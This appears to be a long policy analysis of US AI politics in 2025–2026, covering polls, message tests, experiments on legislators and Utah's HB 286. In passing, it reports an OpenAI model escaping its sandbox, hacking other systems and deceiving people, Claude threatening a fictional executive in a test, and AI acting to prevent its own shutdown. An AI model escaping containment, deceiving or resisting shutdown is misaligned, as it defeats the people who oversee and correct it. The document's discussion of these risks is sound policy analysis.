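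The section's passage is also weak evidence of what members wanted, for much the same reason as the 99–1 vote. It was part of a 1,259-page defence act, and members who voted for the act might have had strong views on AGI or none. At most, its passage shows that the negotiators from the two chambers found the section acceptable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it helped shape both the Senate's and the House's versions of the section. It also says it lobbied for section 1513, on protecting military AI from theft and tampering, and helped section 1533, on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, survive the final negotiations. ARI doesn't name the members it persuaded or the words it contributed, and a lobbying group has good reason to overstate its influence. But negotiators drew on both versions for the merged text, so the idea had supporters in each chamber.

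ARI describes the section as preparation for "tomorrow's AI risks", but also promises that the United States will be ready for "the AGI moment" and "will not fall behind" in adopting the technology. In June it had led a letter about children and artists. It apparently chose whichever argument its audience would accept, which for the armed services committees was military strength. This fits the weak version of the China explanation, in which rivalry with China is a respectable way to express other fears. It also means that the only concern about AGI to become law in 2025 did so without help from the campaign about children.

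It is doubtful that the committee will achieve anything. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis from LawAI, point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Busy officials could hand the work to subordinates and treat the report as a formality. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating it, there was no public evidence that the committee existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

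In his AI strategy of January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, the risks of an AI system not doing what its operators intend. In March, Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind the bill on forecasting AI's effects on work, asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on the committee's plans. Banks suggested that the committee focus on subjects related to competition with China.

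## What polls and experiments show about voters

Members of Congress can worry about chatbots, layoffs and superintelligence at the same time, but they have to decide which to campaign on, and voters influence that choice. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, reports that state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians when they set priorities, and that the constituents who influence them most are politically engaged partisans. If Congress is similar, a danger that most people find mildly worrying may count for less than one that a party's most active supporters feel strongly about.

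In 2025 the supporters of preemption offered something on child safety three times, but nothing to people worried about superintelligence. They seem to have judged that voters cared more about child safety, and polls and experiments can help show whether they were right.

### What people say they worry about

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to involve the public in AI policy, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

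When asked about AI, 57 percent of the same people were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on human relationships. The Seismic Foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), adds that 52 percent of parents would worry if their child became friends with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those content with current rules by three to one. Trippenbach and colleagues also put concern about loss of control at around 60 percent in this survey and others, and think it has held steady.

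When pollsters ask people whether they are concerned, about as many say yes for loss of control as for jobs or relationships. But saying yes is easy, and a respondent can be concerned about all three and many other things. Sander Volten, who founded Seismic, said the data proved that AI was already a matter of public concern. People were concerned, but AI's low rank suggests that the issue had low salience and that few would have picked a candidate because of it. Four of the five countries are European, so the averages are only a rough guide to American voters.

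The Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against preemption, ran two polls of Americans. Its campaigning is a reason for some caution, although it tried to word its questions neutrally and a few respondents accused it of favouring the AI industry. The first poll, in September 2025, found overwhelming support for penalising AI companies that harm children and consumers. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes the second, larger poll of almost 6,200 people, which had a national sample and extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. In that poll, 36 percent called AI a big threat, another 35 percent called it concerning, and only 8 percent found it exciting. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and about 76 percent wanted employers to report layoffs caused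 by AI, much as Hawley and Warner had proposed.

People were less worried about their own lives. While 27 percent were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, 47 percent were not worried at all. When parents chose from a list of worries about their children's future, 38 percent picked AI's effect on job prospects. This was well behind health (51 percent), crime (50 percent) and the quality of schools (47 percent), but level with the country's political direction and far ahead of climate change (21 percent). The list is a better guide to salience than the other questions, and AI ranked somewhere in the middle.

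Toscano and Stone also described five ways an AI system could do harm and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties.

| What the AI system does | Share who favour major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
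| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Respondents distinguished between serious and trivial harms, but they wanted to punish the company behind a rogue AI as much as one whose chatbot had talked a child into suicide. This is evidence against the view that voters care about children and regard loss of control as science fiction. It may not show concern about extinction, though, because the rogue AI caused a power cut, and people are used to the idea of fining a company whose product fails.

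The poll included an experiment on whether AI, as a political issue, could sway elections. Each respondent heard about one imaginary candidate for Congress, either a Republican or a Democrat, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents then said whether what they heard made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Respondents were assigned to candidates at random, so differences between the groups should reflect the candidates and not the respondents.

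Candidates of both parties gained support by backing liability for harm to children. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, even among Trump voters. They mostly did not lose support in other states, although Republicans in Michigan, a swing state, also disliked preemption. If voters felt the same way six months earlier, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a good electoral reason to oppose the moratorium, whatever she thought of AI.

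Toscano and Stone advise readers to treat such answers with some skepticism, since people may not know what would change their vote. The experiment also included no hypothetical candidates who wanted to test frontier models or stop superintelligence. It shows that protecting children is a safe position for a candidate, but it can't show whether warning about extinction would be a worse one.

More recent polls find more alarm. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Roughly half felt that way about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. A week or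 so earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

These figures are not good evidence of what voters thought in 2025, because they come from the weeks after the two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction. The phrase "human control" is also vague enough to cover worries about both a superintelligence that nobody can switch off and an employer who lets software decide whom to fire. But the figures give little support to the idea that voters were pressing Congress to win a race with China, since that goal ranked last among those that Ortutay and Sanders list.

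### A test of eighteen messages

Ordinary polls let people agree with every message, so they are little help to a campaigner who has to choose one. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues made 1,063 Americans choose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (roughly the extinction argument).

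Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

Suppose one question shows a message about layoffs, one about children, one about extinction, and a real message from the mental health theme: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The respondent picks the layoffs message as the most compelling and the therapist message as the least. In the simplest form of scoring, the layoffs message gets +1, the therapist message gets −1, and the other two get 0. This answer settles five of the six possible comparisons between the messages, because the respondent ranked layoffs above the other three and the therapist message below the other three. The only comparison left is between children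 and extinction, which a later question may settle.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 places for 18 messages. On average, then, each respondent saw every message a little over three times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A theme's score is the average for its three messages, and a score of zero means that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. The themes finished in this order:

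| Place | Theme | How its messages did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs | Clearly ahead overall |
| 2 | Children | Highly effective, with the least variation between messages |
| 3 | Weapons of mass destruction | Modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| 4 and 5 | Inequality; mental health | More often worst than best, though mental health averages zero without the therapist message |
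| 6 | Existential risk | Lowest score |

The two leading themes, children and jobs, are the ones we would expect if Congress's concern rested on near-term harms. Messages about children ranked second even among people without children, and focus group participants kept bringing up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Participants also cared a great deal about losing work to AI. But the jobs theme has a weakness that its scores don't show, because participants rarely saw job loss as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

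Extinction did badly with nearly every group, but it came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result in calling it the lowest theme "across all demographics". Weapons came third, and a terrorist who uses AI to build a weapon is also a catastrophic risk. The message test is therefore stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that world events had raised the score for weapons, and they ran the test just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

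MaxDiff measures relative appeal. Each answer gives one message +1 and another −1, so the scores sum to zero and some theme has to come last, however persuasive they all are. Extinction could have come sixth even if all 18 messages would have moved people to call their senator, and jobs could have come first even if none would have. A message could score well without changing anyone's mind, and nobody in the survey signed a petition or called anyone. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. The therapist message alone lowered its whole theme's score, and a poor message about extinction could have done the same.

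Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, recommend that campaigners start with harms that people already feel. Most of their paper argues for that strategy, and they use the message test to confirm the argument. They give psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people shy away from reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that have affected their own lives. Each reason is plausible, but Trippenbach and Scala concede that there is no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies when people hear about AI.

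The paper also gives an obvious counterexample to the first reason. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was almost entirely about death. The paper's explanation is that the audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many of them remembered the Second World War. If that is right, extinction messages in October 2025 had a problem more because nothing like the danger had ever happened than because they mentioned death.

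### Whether one worry crowds out another

Chatbots and jobs may be more popular themes than extinction, but they dilute concern about extinction only if they take attention away from it. For years people argued mostly about the opposite effect. Critics complained that the extinction argument distracted the public from harms that AI was already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through this complaint premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown while people talked more about extinction.

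Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

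In each experiment in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, one group read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of writing. Afterwards everyone rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

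The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four of them would pass that threshold by luck alone, so the p-values here are adjusted upwards to allow for the number of tests.

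| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
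| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading just five headlines about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause existential harm, an increase of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7 percent of its range. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they increased it.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check their earlier findings, and with more participants the effect disappeared. The earlier result was probably a fluke, though they could still have missed a small distraction effect.

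People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. But they expected the two to have about the same impact if they happened. This is a little strange, since existential harm means the end of humanity, and people may not have taken the questions literally.

Dilution, however, would be the reverse effect, in which reading about near-term harms lowers concern about extinction. Someone would need to test for it to know whether Hawley's chatbot hearing drew attention away from superintelligence. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate dangers, and in the third experiment its members also rated existential risks. The article charts these ratings but gives no effect size or test for them, because its hypothesis was about distraction from immediate harms. It therefore offers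 no finding on dilution in either direction, but anyone could do the calculation with the data Hoes and Gilardi have deposited in a public archive.

The effect may not be the same in both directions. Reading about extinction gives people no reason to think that biased software has gone away, but reading about biased software could change how much they worry about losing control of AI. They might come to see AI as a faulty product like any other, which regulators can deal with, and worry less. Or they might just as easily lose trust in AI companies and become readier to believe the worst. Even a clear answer from the 2024 data would leave some doubt, because those headlines were about discrimination and misinformation, while Congress in 2025 was hearing from parents whose children had died.

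Some indirect evidence suggests that worries about AI reinforce each other. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, asked people about 16 concerns about AI and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. People who worry a lot about one danger tend to worry about the others, which would be surprising if worrying about one made people worry less about the rest. But the study compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how a person's worries change when they hear more about chatbots.

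Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of Adam Raine's death. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, and so did searches for "AI regulation", which years of warnings about extinction had barely affected. The researchers present this as proof that stories about suicide move the public and warnings about extinction do not. It is also a small piece of evidence against dilution, since interest in extinction rose while public attention was on a child's death. However, search figures fluctuate with the news, and these started from almost nothing.

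No later experiment seems to have filled the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard that heard a talk about extinction in March 2026, so it concerns the effect of the extinction argument itself. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for the effect on individuals, and leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

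Congress could also neglect extinction even if no voter became less worried about it. Voters might, for example, write to their senators only about chatbots.

### From present harms to future ones

Campaigners rarely present one danger in isolation, as the headline experiments did, and many move from one danger to the next. Engagious, a research firm, tested this approach in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each line.

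Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a four-step script. It starts with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and a sense that AI is dehumanising. It then moves to an emerging problem, and then to future ones, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, and AI threatening humans by itself. It ends with what the government should do. The firm says this worked with both conservative and liberal men and women.

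The difference between the two rounds is more informative than the recommendation. In the first round, in July, Engagious also started the script with present concerns, then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that catastrophic risk was real. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, became known. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident.

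Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious had expected that credibility gained by talking about jobs and children would carry over to catastrophic risk. It had not foreseen that people would also need a real example. This fits the explanation for the success of *The Day After*. It also suggests that campaigners had a harder task in 2025, when they could cite experiments, such as the one in which Claude threatened a fictional executive, but no comparable incident outside a laboratory.

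All participants heard a script with the present harms first, and Engagious does not report trying one that began with extinction, so the tests can't show that the order matters. Between the rounds, the firm also made several changes at once. It added the incident, dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not found compelling, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The summary gives no dial scores or number of participants. Focus groups are usually small, and their members hear each other talk, so one horrified person can affect the rest. They are good for learning why a message fails but poor for estimating how many voters it would win over.

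Participants in the first round supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and this result looks more solid. The first of the six policies would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, as in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. The others included mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, and freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing. Conservatives distrusted regulation in general but accepted these measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. If voters at large also support such policies regardless of their worries, a senator would not need to convince them that AI could cause extinction before asking them to support a bill to prevent it.

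Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any rules the United States adopted, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Mark Beall had asked Congress for something similar in June 2025. The White House instead concluded from the same concern that the country should have fewer rules.

Other studies suggest that people take catastrophic risk more seriously once they know more. In an American survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Those who knew most about AI were more likely to see the risks of superhuman AI as a good reason not to develop it. The institute campaigns against developing superhuman AI. Knowledge also may not be the cause, because people who already fear AI may read more about it.

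In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson had people spend about three minutes reading an article explaining superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot was small, and people who have just read a persuasive article may tell a researcher what the researcher seems to want to hear. But Wilson asked people whether they had changed their minds, which the October message test did not do. The argument about superintelligence may persuade many people who read it, even though it does worse than jobs and children when people compare slogans.

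### An experiment on politicians

None of these studies included the people who vote on bills. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, came closest to testing them. In late 2021 they worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

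Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and randomly sent each legislator one. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also varied in theme, with some stressing economic and technological competition and others ethical and social effects. Every email invited the legislator to an online seminar. They then tracked who clicked on the links, registered for the seminar or attended it.

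Stories engaged legislators at least as well as expert information did. The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, each relative to the control emails. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to a control email, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI and in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures.

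State legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition, judging by the links they clicked. One of the competition stories was about rivalry with China, and it did not easily win out, which suggests that this was not their main concern. This finding is the most relevant to Congress, but state legislators have little to do with foreign policy, and members of a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party might well click on different links.

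The experiment also helps explain why the chatbot hearing affected Hawley so strongly, who said that talking to parents had convinced him. A story about one person harmed by a machine could hold a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet could. In 2025 campaigners for children had many such stories, while people who feared extinction had none because the harm they feared had not happened.

None of the emails warned of extinction, and Schiff and Schiff sent them a year before ChatGPT came out, when most legislators had probably given AI little thought. A click also measures only attention, and a legislator risks much less by clicking than by voting against the industry. Sending congressional offices a message about a teenager's death, superintelligence, or both would come much closer to settling the matter, but nobody appears to have run that experiment.

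A follow-up survey of the same legislators suggests why the choice of theme may matter later. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) drew on answers from 129 of them in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022 Republicans and Democrats often agreed about AI, because the subject was not yet associated with either party and its supporters could present it in whatever terms caused least offence. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, and as proposals moved from setting up task forces to imposing rules.

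On this account, the grievance that AI is linked to matters a good deal. Members of both parties want to protect children, and the GUARD Act drew cosponsors from each. A demand for stronger unions, such as the one in Sanders's report on jobs, is likely to lose the support of most Republicans. However, only about 2 percent of the legislators answered the survey, and they were probably those already interested in AI.

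## The arguments for and against joining the causes

Campaigners who fear extinction can join forces in three ways with people who worry about children or jobs. They can put all the dangers into one message, as a youth-led AI safety group did in October 2026. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists the group's top goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and promoting design that helps and protects users. They can put several dangers into one bill, as Hawley and Blumenthal did in S. 2938. Or they can form a coalition whose members work together where their aims coincide and otherwise keep their own messages and bills.

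A group can do one of these without the others. For instance, it could help parents defend state laws while asking Congress for a bill that deals only with frontier models. An argument against one form of bundling may therefore not apply to the others.

| Form | Main argument for it | Main arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Everyday harms get politicians to pay attention to AI | Politicians may attend only to the everyday harms |
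| One bill | Unaccountable developers cause all the harms, so one law could address them | The remedy for one harm may do nothing about another; talk of children may hide rules on frontier models |
| One coalition | Parents, workers and neighbours of data centres have votes | The movement may drift from its founders' aims; members may use one word for different goals |

### One message

The argument from salience has three premises and a conclusion:

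1. Politicians respond to dangers that voters notice, and voters notice harm to children and lost jobs.
2. Once those harms have put AI on the agenda, politicians will want rules on how companies design and test AI systems in general.
3. Such rules would also reduce catastrophic risk.
4. Campaigners against catastrophic risk should therefore talk about everyday harms too.

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media thinks the first part of this has already happened. He told Transformer in November 2025 that concern for children had got people talking about safety, when before they had asked only how to beat China. He compares AI models to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before selling. A developer required to check its model for anything harmful it might do could find that it encourages self-harm and also that it helps people build weapons.

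But Weiss's own experience suggests that politicians may not want general rules. Common Sense Media lobbied for a California bill, AB 1064, that originally required developers to put their products through a safety audit. A weaker version without the audit reached Governor Newsom, who still vetoed it because he feared it might stop minors using chatbots at all. Supporters of bundling often cite Britain's Online Safety Act, which did expand after it passed, but the additions, such as deepfakes and chatbots, are still harms that people meet online. The White House's 2026 framework for federal AI law covered child safety and data centres but left out loss of control, as Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* pointed out.

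A joint message might still do no harm if people can worry about more than one AI danger at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they usually can. He argues that hearing about a new danger doesn't normally make people less afraid of the old ones, and that most measures against one danger either help with the others or don't affect them. He allows for some exceptions, since money for safety work is limited and a critic who hears five concerns may attack the weakest and ignore the rest.

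Mowshowitz also gives an example that counts against joining the causes. He thinks campaigns about "AI ethics", which deal with harms such as bias, turned the Trump administration and many people in Congress against the word "safety". In his experience, these people are willing to discuss extinction once someone has explained it, but the word "safety" makes it hard to get them to listen.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, used to argue that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already doing. After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The experiments measured the effect on individual opinions, and he said he had seen no distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments either. He said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, AI safety and AI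 ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together. If so, each side gained without a joint message or organisation, so the example is better evidence that the causes are compatible than that campaigners need to merge them.

Narayanan gave up the claim that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms. The reverse could still happen, because measures against present harms may leave the risk of extinction in place. A halt to the development of more powerful AI would postpone many threats to jobs as well as the threat to human survival, but a company that makes its chatbot safe for teenagers can carry on building superintelligence. Someone who thinks chatbots are the real problem may be satisfied, and take their money and effort elsewhere, long before someone who fears extinction.

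This reply can be overstated, because neither group's remedy would give the other everything it wants. A halt to new models, for example, would have left the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used on sale, so parents would still have needed a law of their own.

### One bill

Alex McCoy, who organises the left for a campaign group called Humans First, thinks the different complaints about AI have a common cause. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, he describes complaints about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as "symptoms", and blames billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody and are gathering enormous power. If McCoy is right, and a law could make developers answerable for what they build, that one law would help parents, workers and people who fear extinction.

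McCoy's diagnosis fits harm to children best. It fits job loss less well, because a developer could test its system thoroughly and publish every result, and an accounting firm that bought the system could still decide to use it as intended and dismiss half its staff. Loss of control could also happen to a conscientious developer, since nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and a government laboratory that answered to voters would have the same problem. Accountability would probably make developers more careful, but that is not enough to support his argument.

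In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht raises the problem of remedy mismatch. Legislators can respond to a popular worry in many ways, and the narrow remedies are easier to pass but do little about loss of control. A group that cares mainly about children or jobs has no good reason to hold out for a broader law when a narrow one would meet its needs. Popular worries will therefore tend to produce laws that don't address frontier AI.

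The bills of 2025 support this argument. An age check under the GUARD Act would establish a user's age, but not whether the model is hiding its abilities from its developer. The quarterly layoff reports that Hawley and Warner proposed would count workers only after AI had replaced them. Leicht thinks the causes also overlap less than they once did. Some states already require basic transparency from frontier developers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already exists, so legislators have already done much of what would please everyone.

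Campaigners could try to add a clause on frontier models to a popular bill about something else. Leicht expects sponsors to drop such clauses late in negotiations, when they need one more vote or the industry's consent. Leading the Future, the industry's campaign fund, which began with $100 million, might not risk attacking a child-safety bill, but it could defeat a clause that few voters would miss. In Leicht's worst case, child-safety groups notice this, decide that frontier groups attract the wrong kind of lobbyist, and start meeting without them.

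The mismatch is real for age checks and layoff reports, but other remedies serve several purposes. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that she favours making companies design for safety from the start, because this also guards against risks nobody has thought of yet. Miles Brundage wanted federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies that would also cover risks to children. This would reverse the usual order by starting with frontier AI and adding children's safety. Two months later a Republican in Utah introduced a bill along those lines.

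### Utah's HB 286 and the charge of concealment

Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish two safety plans and follow them. The table compares the plans as set out in the 28 January version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
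|---|---|---|
| Danger | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property | A chatbot treats a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe distress |
| How it might happen | The model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control | The minor talks to the chatbot |
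| Companies | Those that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and earn at least $500 million a year | The same companies, if they run a chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users |
| Before release | Publish a summary of the risk assessments | Publish a summary of the risk assessments |
| Models used only inside the company | Report on their risks to the state, normally every three months | No duty |

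Companies would have had 15 days to report either kind of safety incident, or 24 hours if a critical incident put lives in imminent danger. The maximum fine was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The reports on internal use would have partly addressed MIRI's complaint about S. 2938, that a company might lose control of a model before releasing it. But the bill prescribed no particular safety measures, so each company would have written its own rules and had to follow them.

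*The AI Safety Racket*, a fiercely partisan article in The Dossier, argued that supporters of HB 286 had presented it as a way to protect children, though most of its text set rules for a few frontier developers. It said that groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on extinction risk, were behind the bill. It concluded that child safety was "window dressing" for rules that Republicans would otherwise have rejected.

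This argument has some merit. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that Fiefia introduced HB 286 to a committee with the story of Adam Raine's death. He told Deseret News (2026) that HB 286 and his separate bill on chatbots both arose because AI was "already shaping kids' lives". When the White House attacked HB 286, MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, described the bill as requiring a child safety plan, protection for whistleblowers and an account of cybersecurity threats. The statement did not mention that the bill also dealt with weapons of mass destruction and with models that evade control.

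The bill's drafting also gives the critics some support. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* defends the bill as largely a copy of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and identifies the child protection plan as the main addition. But the bill also copied California's threshold for company size, so a small firm that made only companion chatbots would not have needed a child protection plan. Character.AI, the start-up whose chatbot Sewell Setzer used, would probably have been exempt. Someone who wanted only to protect children from chatbots would have been unlikely to exempt such firms.

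But the sponsors did not hide the bill's concern with catastrophic risk. Their launch announcement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, referred to "risks to children and to public safety" and to the most severe risks from advanced AI. The bill defines catastrophic risk near the beginning and uses the term in a section heading. A conservative defence of the bill, the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), called it a way to hold the most powerful developers accountable. The bill's duties concerning children were also substantial, and would have applied to the company the Raines were suing.

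The charge is wrong about the bill but partly right about how its supporters described it. A legislator could find the frontier rules by reading a few pages, but a voter who heard about a "kids AI safety bill" had no reason to look for them. The sponsors' poll found that 90 percent of Utah voters favoured requiring developers to manage critical risks "and protect children". Because that question also combined the two issues, the poll doesn't show how many voters would have supported the frontier rules alone.

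A House committee unanimously recommended the bill. On 12 February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). The letter did not explain why. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that a White House official later said the administration had never told a state it could not protect children.

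Utah's leaders then did roughly what Leicht would have predicted. Cullimore said it was better to protect children by regulating consumer products than by regulating the underlying technology, Deseret News (2026) reported. House Speaker Mike Schultz preferred Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, which would have made companion chatbots tell young users every hour to take a break and set penalties when chatbots failed to give suicidal users a crisis hotline. HB 286 died. HB 438 passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

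The clauses on children did not protect the clauses on frontier models, even though Trump had promised in his December order to leave child-safety laws alone. Bundling the two may have hurt the children's cause as well. But the children-only bill also failed, so it is hard to say that parents would have won on their own. One child-safety group did regret losing the whole package. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center blamed the White House memo for dooming the bill. This is slight evidence against Leicht's prediction that such groups will desert their allies.

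### One coalition

One argument for joining the causes is that groups that fear extinction have too little money and too few supporters to match the industry alone. By April 2026 the industry-backed Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. No group that fears extinction can expect to outspend the industry for long. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Parents, workers and people who live near data centres are much more numerous, and they vote. McCoy concludes that AI safety will always be weaker than the industry "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together".

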